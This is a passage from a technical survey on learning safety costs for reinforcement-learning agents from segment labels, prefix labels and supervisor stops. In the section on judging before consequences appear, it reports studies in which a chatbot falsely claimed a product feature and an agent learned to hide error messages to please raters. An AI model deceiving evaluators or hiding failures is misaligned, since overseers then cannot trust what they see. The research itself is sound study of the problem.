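Totals can still be too coarse for learning a cost for every step. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) gives an example in which each item in a group of k has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the group's average. A predictor that always answers ½ has an expected squared error of 1/(12k) on the groups and 1/12 on single items, so with groups of fifty, its error is fifty times smaller on the groups than on the items. An agent that has to keep every step safe needs to know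 how much each step contributed to the total, which an agent that only has to maximize total reward may not need to know.

This loss is milder than the exponential one. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) proves that a learner given the share of positives in each group of k needs only k times as much data.

### Larger problems and unequal cuts

The bounds of Du and colleagues assume a separate reward for each pair of state and action, which is impossible in a large or continuous environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each pair by d features and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them, so its bounds don't depend on the number of states. For yes-or-no feedback, the exponential factor is still e^(k r_max/2), and the lower bound contains the same factor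 without the constant c, provided r_max is at least 0.5. For sums, both bounds are of order d√(TN), apart from logarithms and terms that matter less as N grows.

The experiments used 24-step episodes and 20 runs per setting. Regret again fell substantially with more segments under yes-or-no feedback and changed little under sum feedback. With r_max at only 0.1, the exponential factor was about 3.3 for whole episodes and 1.05 for single steps. This is a milder test than the earlier one, but it shows that shorter segments help even when the sigmoid is far from flat.

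Liu and colleagues also let the segments differ in length. The algorithm watches a whole episode, chooses where to cut it, and only then receives the signals. In their bound, a segment of length ℓ contributes a term

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+2+e^{-\ell r_{\max}},$$

and regret grows with the square root of the sum of these terms. Because the term rises ever more steeply with ℓ, one long segment costs more than several short ones save. Take a 24-step episode with r_max = 0.5 and four segments. Equal segments of six steps give a sum of about 89, while lengths of 3, 3, 3 and 15 give about 1,830, which raises this part of the bound by a factor of 4.5. For a fixed number of segments, equal cuts therefore minimize the dominant term. In tests with four and six segments, equal cuts had the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven.

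Liu and colleagues leave open whether this preference for equal cuts comes from the problem or from their method of analysis. They give no lower bound for unequal cuts, and their analysis doesn't rule out an algorithm that does better by cutting where the behaviour changes.

Equal-length segments may not be best for safety labels. By the entropy calculation above, a label is most informative when the segment is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the delivery robot's violation rate is 1% per step on open pavement and 10% at crossings, the most informative lengths are about 69 steps on pavement and 7 at crossings.

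### From summed reward to the any-unsafe-step rule

None of these regret bounds carries over directly to safety labels, because a sigmoid of summed reward is a different rule from "one unsafe step makes the segment unsafe". In a sum, good steps can make up for a bad one. If the robot knocks someone over and then drives well for forty steps, the total may be positive and a thumbs-up likely, but the safety label is still "unsafe". The sigmoid rule also makes labels random. A segment with zero reward at every step gets a thumbs-up half the time, whereas a faultless evaluator always labels a harmless segment "safe".

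Multiple-instance learning is a better match, and its best-known result on group size seems to point the other way. Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the bags. Their result uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of items that the rules can divide into positive and negative in every possible way. If the rules for single steps have VC dimension d, the corresponding rules for segments of up to k steps have a VC dimension of at most

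$$\max\{16,\ 2d\log_2(2ek)\}.$$

With d = 10, lengthening segments tenfold, from 50 to 500 steps, raises this bound by only 41%, from about 162 to 228.

The proof is a counting argument. If each segment has at most k steps, n segments contain at most nk steps. By a classical lemma, rules of VC dimension d can label that many steps in at most (enk/d)ᵈ different ways, and the labels on the steps determine the labels on the segments. Producing every possible combination of labels on n segments requires at least 2ⁿ different labellings of the steps. Since 2ⁿ grows much faster with n than (enk/d)ᵈ, n can't be much larger than d log k.

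The theorem also holds however the steps in a segment depend on each other, as consecutive steps in a run do. The labelling rule can be any yes-or-no function of the step labels, such as "at least one unsafe step" or "more than two unsafe steps", as long as the learner knows the rule in advance. Sabato and Tishby show that the logarithm is necessary in general, because under the any-positive rule the VC dimension grows in proportion to d log k for some sets of rules.

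### Why the two results do not conflict

Du and colleagues find an exponential penalty for long segments, while Sabato and Tishby find a logarithmic one, but they define success differently. Sabato and Tishby ask how many labels a learner needs to predict the labels of new bags, which is easy when nearly all bags have the same label. With the robot's 500-step segments, a rule that calls every step unsafe is wrong about 99% of the steps. It still predicts the segment label correctly 99.3% of the time, which is enough for a learner that only has to keep its error on segment labels below 1%.

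*SafeMIL* (2025), which applies the any-positive rule to learning safe behaviour from demonstrations, describes classifying bags and classifying the items in them as separate tasks. A cost function for training an agent requires classifying items, but Sabato and Tishby's bound covers only classifying bags.

To exclude the rule that labels every segment unsafe, the learner has to see some safe segments, or at least aim for an error smaller than their share. That share is (1 − p)ᵏ, or roughly e^(−pk). To find one safe example, the delivery robot's evaluator has to label an average of 1.7 segments of 50 steps, 152 segments of 500 steps, or about 23,000 whole runs. So the number of labels needed also grows exponentially with segment length under the any-unsafe-step rule, with the violation rate p in the exponent. The logarithmic bound doesn't include this growth because it holds the permitted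 error fixed as segments get longer.

The sigmoid model has the same structure. Du and colleagues derive their lower bound from pairs of problems in which the best and second-best actions produce almost the same signals on long segments. A learner that confused the two actions would still predict the signals almost perfectly and would pass Sabato and Tishby's test, but its agent would keep choosing the worse action and its regret would grow.

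### Enough labels, but too much computation

Having enough labels doesn't guarantee that a computer can find a good rule in reasonable time. Suppose a step is unsafe when each of several measurements lies within a certain range, such as speed between two values and distance to the nearest person between two others. Geometrically, this rule is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Sabato and Tishby recount a result by Auer and colleagues (1998) about learning these boxes from bags whose items can depend on each other in any way. No algorithm can do this in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of measurements unless RP = NP. That would mean randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

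Dependence between the items makes the problem hard. If the items in a bag are independent, Blum and Kalai give a polynomial-time algorithm for the same boxes. The number of bags it needs grows roughly as d²k/ε², where d is now the number of measurements and ε the permitted error. This is linear in the bag size k instead of logarithmic, so the algorithm runs in a manageable time but uses more labels than the best possible learner.

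For dependent items, Sabato and Tishby's algorithm repeatedly calls an ordinary learner for single items, each time giving more weight to the bags that earlier attempts got wrong. It then combines the results into one rule for bags. The running time is polynomial in the bag size, but the ordinary learner must efficiently handle errors in one direction, such as "unsafe" labels on safe steps. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) later gave learning guarantees for some multiple-instance problems without assuming that such a learner exists or that the items are independent.

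## Which hazards disappear when a segment is cut short?

The calculations so far assume that labels are correct, but a person who sees a short clip can miss a hazard that would be obvious in a longer one. If labellers recognised every violation however little they saw, labelling single steps would locate violations best, and the only drawback would be the number of labels. This section assumes that labellers see only the steps they label.

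### Four hazards that need context

Some harm happens only when small effects add up past a limit. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying glass vials that survive a few bumps over kerbs but crack after more than thirty. Each bump looks harmless, so a labeller who sees one or two at a time has no reason to object. Low and colleagues test a similar rule, in which each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and a run becomes unacceptable once its hidden total passes 25. If a labeller judged each 20-step clip against that limit, starting from zero every time, no clip could fail, even if every step had a cost of 1. Low and colleagues avoid this in their labels by counting from the start of the run.

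Scaling the limit to the length of the clip, as Gong and colleagues do, also avoids the problem, because the whole run stays within the limit if every clip stays within its share. But scaling creates false alarms. With a limit of thirty bumps in 1,000 steps, a fifty-step clip is allowed 1.5, so a clip with two bumps fails even if they are the only ones in the run.

An action can also be unsafe because of what came before it. Suppose a pedestrian notices that a robot's brakes are failing and presses the emergency stop at step 300, but the robot restarts by itself at step 340. A clip of steps 330 to 350 leaves out the emergency stop, so it appears to show a parked robot setting off normally.

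In this case, even a longer clip may not be enough. If the state doesn't record the emergency stop, RLSF assigns the same cost to setting off after it as after an ordinary pause, even when all the labels are right. Low and colleagues train a network to estimate costs using a summary of the earlier steps, so the cost of a step can depend on its history. They also give this summary to the policy, which otherwise couldn't distinguish the two situations either.

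In other cases, the harm comes after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash, so its total reward is 0. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape, which loses it some reward. The usual preference model compares only these totals, so it predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash.

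Knox and colleagues propose comparing clips by their regret, which here means how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the environment has no randomness, it is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where R is the clip's total reward and V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The clip that ends before an unavoidable crash has a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. If a scrape was the best possible outcome for the other car, its clip has a regret of −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, so it is the better one.

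In a simple grid world, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a related model, which sums the reward within the clip and a value for the state where the clip ends. People can therefore consider what happens after a clip, but only if they can foresee it. A rater who didn't notice the wall would probably prefer the clip that ends just before the crash.

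Some preference models, such as the one in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), make the reward for a step depend on a fixed number of steps that follow it. The model can only use steps inside the segment, so it has little information about what follows the last few steps, which make up a large share of a short segment.

Finally, the same action can be right or wrong depending on conditions outside the clip. In Low and colleagues' driving example, a car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. A clip that starts after the car has passed the pothole shows only a car outside its lane. The labeller may label a justified swerve unsafe or, after seeing many justified ones, label a reckless one safe. Low and colleagues add that the right judgement can depend on the size of the pothole, the animal's behaviour and the weather.

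A longer clip helps only if it shows the relevant condition. *FARPLS* (2024), which describes a system for helping people compare robot trajectories, reports that participants would have considered contact force and power use if they had known them, but the videos showed neither. If a robot arm grips too hard, a ten-second clip may not reveal it any better than a one-second clip.

### How often a cut splits a hazard

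The hazard span w is the number of consecutive steps a labeller must see to recognise a hazard. For the restart after the emergency stop, w is 41, because the labeller has to see all of steps 300 to 340.

If segment boundaries fall at random, the hazard is equally likely to start at any of the k positions in a segment. It fits inside the segment only if it starts at one of the first k − w + 1. The probability that the cut keeps it whole is therefore

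$$\frac{k-w+1}{k}\quad\text{for } k\ge w,$$

and zero for shorter segments. The figures below are illustrative calculations from this formula.

| Segment length k | Hazard visible in one step (w = 1) | Ten-step hazard (w = 10) | Restart after emergency stop (w = 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 55% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 82% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 91% | 60% |
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 92% |

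A segment just long enough to contain a hazard usually splits it. To keep a hazard of w steps whole 90% of the time, the segment length k must be at least 10(w − 1) steps, which is 90 for the ten-step hazard and 400 for the restart.

This is the formula for the harmless ramp that shares a segment with a later violation, with w − 1 in place of j. Longer segments therefore keep more hazards whole, but they also put more harmless steps in the same segments as violations.

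The formula treats recognition as all or nothing, but a labeller may well recognise a ten-step hazard after seeing nine steps, or may miss it even after seeing all ten. For harm that accumulates, w can be nearly as long as the run. If the relevant condition never appears in the recording, no segment is long enough to reveal the hazard.

### How missed hazards affect the learned cost

When labellers miss a hazard, they label its unsafe steps "safe". RLSF's guarantee that the learned cost is never too low assumes that this doesn't happen. Without that assumption, the difference between the learned cost c\* and the true cost c becomes

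$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_*\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{visits to safe states with }u>g]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{visits to unsafe states with }u\le g],$$

where u and g are again the numbers of times a state appears in segments labelled "unsafe" and "safe". False alarms raise the learned cost and missed hazards lower it, so the total can be too high or too low.

Suppose a run's only violation is a ten-step hazard, the labeller recognises it only when a segment contains all of it, and the robot visits the hazard's states at no other time. RLSF gives these states a cost of 1 if more than half of their labels are "unsafe". For a hazard of w steps, this requires segments of at least 2w − 1 steps, which is 19 here. With 15-step segments, only 40% of the states' labels are "unsafe" on average, so their learned cost tends towards 0.

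More data makes this error more likely. If the hazard has occurred twenty times, there is still a 13% chance that most of its labels are "unsafe". After a thousand occurrences, that chance is practically zero. Other violations in the same segments would lower the 19-step threshold somewhat, but only because the labeller would mark those segments unsafe for an unrelated reason.

Segment length therefore has both a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit depends on the hazard span, here 19 steps. The upper limit depends on the violation rate, and was about 70 steps in the example with scattered violations.

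A policy with one such hazard per run has a true cost of 10, five times the delivery robot's limit of 2. With 15-step segments and enough data, its learned cost is 0. The training algorithm therefore treats the policy as safe and, if the hazard saves time, makes the hazard more frequent.

Labelling the policy's later runs can raise a cost that is too low, but only if the new labels are correct. If the clips stay as short as before, labellers will probably mark most clips of the hazard "safe" by mistake again.

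Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with up to 20% of its labels flipped at random, using four tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was within the limit on all four tasks with no labels flipped, on three with 5% or 10% flipped, and on only one with 20% flipped. Two of the three overshoots at 20% were small, but the third reached 49. These errors were random and went in both directions, so correct labels on similar steps could outweigh them. Hazards missed because a clip is too short are harder to correct, since the same mistake happens every time.

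### How long people need to watch

Research on driving gives some idea of how long people need to understand a scene. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 drivers animated clips of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the drivers placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and indicated whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

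Participants' errors in the number and positions of the cars levelled off with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors in relative speed were still falling between 12 and 20 seconds. Differences in difficulty between scenes are unlikely to explain this, because two groups saw the same 24 scenes with the same endings but different starting points. The group that saw the longer clip judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 scenes. Lu and colleagues suggest that people have to find the cars before they can track how each one moves.

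Drivers who felt they had too little time were not significantly less accurate than the others. If the same is true of labellers, asking them whether a clip was long enough is not a reliable way to choose clip length.

The drivers in this study reconstructed a scene from memory. They weren't labelling AI behaviour, and they didn't have to say whether anything in the scene was dangerous. The speed judgements were also hard, since no car's speed differed from that of the driver's own car by more than 2.5 metres per second.

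*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) tested something closer to hazard recognition. In this simulator study, drivers took over from an automated system 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, these drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout.

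Christiano and colleagues' clips of one to two seconds are very short by comparison, although a simulated robot on its own is easier to follow than traffic. The number of steps a person needs depends on how often the agent acts. At ten steps per second, 7 to 12 seconds is 70 to 120 steps, which is already too long for RLSF in the example with scattered violations. At fifty steps per second, it is 350 to 600 steps.

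In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked six robotics researchers to compare pairs of clips, mostly five seconds long, in which simulated humanoid robots imitated human movements. They then trained a model to predict the researchers' choices. It correctly predicted 91% of the clear preferences when given the whole clip, and its accuracy rose steadily as it was given more of the clip, from one second up to five. Posture errors appeared in short clips, but sliding feet, repeated jitter, drift and recovery from a loss of balance took longer to appear. The researchers always saw the whole clip, though, so the result indicates how much their choices depended on the later seconds, but not how they would have judged a shorter clip.

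### Judging before the consequences appear

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested directly whether people change their minds once they learn the outcome. They recruited 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. Participants rated it from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The chatbot had two versions, one trained on feedback given right after the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied the training feedback for both.

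| Training feedback | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The early ratings were almost the same for both versions, but one led to far more purchases that people regretted, as measured by whether buyers chose to return the product.

The ratings measured satisfaction rather than safety, and training probably explains much of the drop. The version trained on early feedback had learned to please evaluators who didn't know the outcome, for example by falsely claiming that a product had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Ratings of the other version hardly changed, so early judgements are not always misleading. The danger is greatest when training rewards whatever looks good to someone who can't see the consequences, and training on labels for short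 clips could do this too.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this mathematically. In their model, a rater sees only some observations o of a run and forms a belief B about what actually happened. The rater then judges the run by the total reward expected under that belief. Training on these judgements maximizes

$$G_{\text{obs}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid o)}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

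instead of the true total reward G, where τ′ stands for a run that could have produced the observations.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installing software can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent did nothing. If the rater assumes the best, the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when training on these ratings leads to a policy worse than the true optimum, the policy appears better than it is, sacrifices some reward to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that the state fully determines what the rater sees.

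The same reasoning applies to short clips, since a labeller has to guess what happened before and after. If a clip shows the delivery robot parked at a door, and parked robots are nearly always harmless, "safe" is a reasonable guess. But a policy trained on these labels may start blocking doors more often, which would make the guess less reliable. Lang and colleagues show that training would maximize the true reward if the labeller reasoned perfectly and knew the policy exactly, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

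### Hazards visible in a single step

Many hazards, however, need no context. A collision, a broken speed limit or a crossed boundary can be visible in a single step, and a hazard with w = 1 fits in a segment of any length. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels for their obstacle and driving tasks. The cost function in the driving tasks depends on speed, position and distance to other vehicles, all of which a program can read from one state.

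Labels on single steps can also deal with much of the harm that comes later. Suppose a labeller marks the approach to the brick wall safe and the crash itself unsafe. Because training limits the total cost of the run, the policy can still learn to brake before the wall. It fails to learn this only if no labelled segment contains the crash. A harder case is a robot that leaves a parcel on a dark staircase, where someone trips over it an hour after the run ends.

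How much a person has to see also depends on how obvious the hazard is. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Oestmann and colleagues (1988) in which radiologists looked for cancers in X-ray images. With a quarter of a second per image, they found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%.

The hazard span can also differ between a program and a person. A program that reads the car's speed can detect speeding in one step, but a person watching a video needs several steps to see any movement. Drivers in Lu and colleagues' study were still getting better at judging relative speed after 12 seconds. Displaying the speed beside the video would let a person detect speeding in one step.

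## Can a method keep the context and still locate the violation?

If labellers see only the segments they label, RLSF needs a segment length k of at least 2w − 1, where w is the hazard span, or most of the labels on a hazard will miss it. It also needs k to stay below about 1 + 0.69/p, where p is the violation rate, or it will treat typical safe states as unsafe. A length that works has to satisfy both limits:

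$$2w-1\ \le\ k\ <\ 1+\frac{0.69}{p}.$$

No such length exists once w is more than about 1 + 0.35/p. The figures below are illustrative and assume scattered violations.

| Violation rate p | Longest usable segment | Longest hazard span it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 4 |
| 1% | 69 | 35 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 174 |

The delivery robot's restart after an emergency stop has a span of 41 steps, so it needs segments of at least 81. At a violation rate of 1%, segments that long give a cost to ordinary pavement as well as to the restart. If people need seven seconds to understand a scene, as the drivers in Lu, Coster and de Winter's study did, and the robot acts ten times a second, w is 70. The segments then need 139 steps, which is usable only if fewer than about 0.5% of steps are unsafe, and few policies are that safe early in training.

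The limits conflict because k determines both how much the labeller sees and how many steps share a label. Most methods that avoid this conflict set the two separately.

### Watch the whole run, then label its parts

In the protocol Chirra and colleagues describe for RLSF, the evaluator first watches the entire run and then labels each consecutive segment of k steps. Watching the run first removes the lower limit on k for any hazard the recording shows. An evaluator who saw the emergency stop at step 300 can mark the restart unsafe even if the segment is step 340 alone. The designer can then make k as short as the upper limit requires.

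However, the evaluator has to remember the run. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds, and the restart happens more than a minute before the video ends. Replaying parts of the video would help. Knowing how the run ended may also distort the labels. Someone who has seen the robot hit a pedestrian at step 700 may mark its harmless approach unsafe too, and RLSF would then learn a cost for the approach.

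RLSF's cost can't depend on earlier steps, so even correct labels don't help if the state doesn't record the emergency stop. If one restart in twenty follows an emergency stop, RLSF still gives restarting a cost of 0, even when each step is labelled separately and correctly.

Chirra and colleagues' scripted labels can't show whether the protocol helps people.

### Judge everything up to a given step

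TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, keeps the earlier context by having the labeller judge whether a violation has happened at any point from the start of the run up to a given step. This judgement is a prefix label, and the checkpoint interval is the number of steps between consecutive prefix labels.

Suppose a labeller marks the first 20 steps "safe" and the first 40 steps "unsafe". The first violation must then lie between steps 21 and 40. These two prefix labels locate it as precisely as a label on a 20-step segment would, but the labeller can use all 40 steps to judge.

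This reasoning requires violations that can't be undone. Low and colleagues assume that once a prefix is unsafe, every longer prefix of the same run is unsafe too. "Has the robot hit anyone yet?" satisfies this assumption automatically, but "Is the robot blocking a door?" does not. The robot could block a door at step 10, move away at step 15 and get a "safe" label at step 20. If it then blocked another door at step 40, the labels would place the first violation between steps 21 and 40 instead of at step 10. Limits on averages cause the same problem, because a robot whose average speed is too high at step 40 can bring it back under the limit by step 60.

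If the rule allows a budget of unsafe steps, as in Low and colleagues' benchmarks, the interval between a "safe" label and the "unsafe" label that follows it contains the step that exceeded the budget. The first unsafe step may have come much earlier, because a "safe" label at step 20 doesn't show that all twenty steps were harmless.

Prefix labels also stop being informative after the first violation, because every later label must be "unsafe". Suppose the delivery robot's violations are scattered, a single violation makes a prefix unsafe, and checkpoints are twenty steps apart. Of the fifty labels on a run, an average of 4.5 are "safe", one marks the first violation, and the other 44.5 add no information. Labels on fifty separate twenty-step segments would each give information about different steps.

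### How TraCeS turns prefix labels into costs

Let P_t be the estimated probability that no violation has happened by step t, with P₀ = 1. TraCeS writes it as a product with one factor for each step:

$$P_t=f_1f_2\cdots f_t,\qquad f_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}.$$

Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate can never rise as the run continues. This builds in the assumption that violations can't be undone. A factor near 1 means the step adds almost no evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 means the step makes one much more likely.

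The likelihood that Chirra and colleagues found infeasible to train on is also a product over steps, but each factor depends only on the current state and action. TraCeS uses a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order and updates a summary of them as it goes. A second network compares the summaries before and after a step to produce that step's factor. Setting off can therefore have a factor near 1 after an ordinary pause and near 0 after an emergency stop.

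Low and colleagues train both networks to predict the prefix labels, and then define the cost of a step as

$$\tilde c_t=-\log f_t .$$

Suppose that after training on the labels at steps 20 and 40, the estimates are P₂₀ = 0.98 and P₄₀ = 0.05. The first twenty steps then have a total cost of 0.02 and the next twenty have a total of 2.98, so almost all the cost falls in the interval that contains the violation.

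The two labels don't determine how to divide the 2.98 within the interval. A single step with a factor of 0.05 would fit them about as well as twenty steps with factors of 0.86 each. The learner has to use other runs to decide. If one of the twenty actions also appears in similar circumstances in runs labelled "safe", training raises its factor towards 1 and lowers the factors of the remaining actions. This is the same credit assignment problem as before, over twenty steps instead of the whole run. In Low and colleagues' experiments, the cost usually peaked near the step where the true total crossed the limit.

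The costs can go into any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. Low and colleagues want the share of acceptable runs to be at least d, which they set to 0.9. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so a policy has a predicted share of at least d if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log d\approx0.105 .$$

This condition can be much stricter than the original aim. Suppose the estimator gives good runs a probability of 1 and bad runs a probability of 0.001. Each bad run then has a cost of about 6.9, so the limit allows only 1.5% of runs to be bad instead of 10%. Low and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two conditions, but they note that the bound can be very loose for long runs. If the estimator is accurate, the gap makes the policy more cautious, but an estimator that misses a hazard can still make an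 unsafe policy look acceptable.

The method's ability to use context also depends on how much its recurrent network remembers. The network has two layers with only four numbers in each. The benchmark tasks needed little of this memory, because the cost of each step depended on the agent's current speed or position and only the running total depended on the past. None of the tasks required the network to keep track of an emergency stop for forty steps.

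The estimator also helps choose which runs to label. For each step, it outputs a distribution over possible costs. Low and colleagues add up the means and variances of these distributions over a run and ask for labels on the runs whose total cost is most uncertain relative to its mean.

### Ask when the first violation happened

Prefix labels at fixed checkpoints only narrow the first violation to an interval of steps. If violations can't be undone, a labeller can find the exact step by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the robot's first violation is the restart at step 340. The labeller first checks whether anything unsafe has happened by step 500. It has, so they check step 250, find nothing unsafe up to that point, and move on to step 375. Ten of these yes-or-no checks are enough, because they can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes and the run has 1,001,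 including no violation at all. Fifty checkpoint labels, one every twenty steps, would still leave twenty candidate steps, and finding the right one would take up to five more checks.

Halving the run isn't quite the best strategy if violations are scattered. At a violation rate of 1%, the first question should be whether a violation has occurred by step 69, because the answer is about equally likely to be yes or no. Labels on 69-step segments are the most informative for the same reason. Choosing every question this way lowers the average to between eight and nine questions, because the time of the first violation has an entropy of about 8.1 bits.

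Once the first violation is located, the learner has correct labels for that step and all the steps before it, but no information about later steps. To find the next violation, the labeller has to start again from the next step. On average, locating all ten scattered violations would take at least 81 answers, because the run's 1,000 single-step labels contain 81 bits of information. The saving is large because the questions adapt to earlier answers, whereas labels on fixed segments don't.

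However, mistakes do more harm when the questions are adaptive. If a labeller wrongly answers that nothing had happened by step 500, every later question is about the wrong half of the run. With a 5% chance of error on each answer, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Repeating the important questions would reduce this risk but save less work.

A labeller could also pause the video and name the step, but it is uncertain how precisely people can do this. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of a simulated robot. Each video covered 5,000 steps and contained at most one collision with a hazard. The volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which step. Their answers for the same video could differ by hundreds of steps.

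They may still have agreed about when the collision happened. Poletti and colleagues asked when people would intervene, and a cautious person intervenes earlier. Asking for the first unsafe step might get more consistent answers, but a system that collects emergency stops during normal operation records only when someone intervened.

### Stop the run before it goes wrong

Stop-feedback is the signal an agent gets when a supervisor halts its run. It requires no separate labelling session, and a supervisor who has watched from the start has seen all the earlier context. But a good supervisor stops the agent before the violation, so the run may end in a safe state.

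Poletti and colleagues model this anticipation. In state s, the supervisor stops the agent with probability

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]\Big).$$

The expression inside the average is the future cost under the agent's current policy, with later costs weighted less. Larger values of α and γ describe a more cautious supervisor.

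The stopping time depends strongly on γ. For example, suppose the robot is certain to commit one violation with a cost of 1, and α is 1. If γ is 0.8, the probability that the supervisor has already stopped the robot reaches about 50% nine steps before the violation. If γ is 0.98, it reaches 50% about 212 steps before. A learner that treats the final state of a halted run as unsafe could therefore mislabel a place far from the hazard.

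Poletti and colleagues' learner instead looks for a cost function that would make the observed stops likely. It also uses runs that nobody stopped, since these suggest that the agent wasn't heading for danger. In a simulated environment with five hazards, an agent trained this way earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the simulated supervisor followed exactly the model the learner assumed, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, which made the problem much easier than learning from people.

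The volunteers' answers give the model some support. In three of the four videos whose results Poletti and colleagues plot, the median stopping time was close to the model's prediction for at least one value of γ. But they tried four values for each video, and the best one could differ between videos. Someone using the method would have to estimate how cautious each supervisor is, and an error in γ would shift the learned hazard forwards or backwards.

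Stops are also rare once the agent behaves reasonably well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore classes them as a supplement to other feedback, too infrequent and uninformative to learn a reward function from. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* that stops are enough to learn a safe policy. The two positions are compatible because Gelo and colleagues already have the reward for every recorded step and only need to learn the constraint. Their stops are also probably more precise than a person's would be, since an automated evaluator ends each run exactly at its first unsafe step.

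### Spread the cost back to earlier steps

Gelo and colleagues start with the location of the violation and try to find the earlier steps that led to it. They give a run a total cost of 1 if it ended in a violation and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network learns to predict this total, and they then apply it to the first step, the first two steps, and so on. The cost of a step is the change that it makes to the prediction:

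$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},\qquad \hat C_0=0,$$

where Ĉ_t is the prediction after t steps. The last step also receives whatever correction is necessary to make the costs add up to the run's true total.

Suppose a short run ends with the delivery robot in a cycle lane. The prediction is 0.10 on the pavement, 0.60 when the robot turns down a ramp, 0.90 at the edge of the lane and 0.95 inside it. The costs are 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, and the correction adds another 0.05 to the last step. Half the cost is now on the turn, when the robot could still have avoided the lane.

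Unlike in TraCeS, costs can also be negative. If the robot turns down the ramp but then steers back to the pavement, the prediction falls and the steering gets a negative cost. The total for this safe run is still 0.

Redistribution leaves the total cost of every run unchanged, so every policy's expected total cost is unchanged too. Gelo and colleagues prove from this that the same policies satisfy the constraint before and after redistribution, and that the best policy stays the same. The result holds however inaccurate the network is, so it can't show that the costs are on the right steps. If a network always predicted a violation at the first step, it would put the full cost of every unsafe run there, and the theorem would still hold.

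The proof also applies to undiscounted totals, while the training algorithm discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost counts 65% more if it moves fifty steps earlier. Redistribution can therefore change how the algorithm ranks policies.

Redistributing the cost is meant to make training easier. Without it, the agent receives a cost only at the end of an unsafe run and has to estimate how dangerous all the earlier states are. Gelo and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous sphere. For each task, they recorded 5,000 runs by policies that ignored safety. They compared redistribution with leaving the cost on the final step, using a classifier to estimate how hazardous each step was, and ignoring safety.

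Redistribution reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, its reward was not significantly different from that of the policy that ignored safety (p = 0.35), although with only five training runs per method the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. In maps of the learned danger on the highway, only positions almost touching another car looked dangerous when the cost was left on the final step. After redistribution, the danger rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

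Gelo and colleagues also moved the stopping points by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in another test, flipped 20% of the labels. Violation rates changed less with redistribution than with the other two methods that used safety labels. Human stopping times may be harder to handle because anticipation makes them consistently early, whereas the simulated shifts were equally likely to be early or late.

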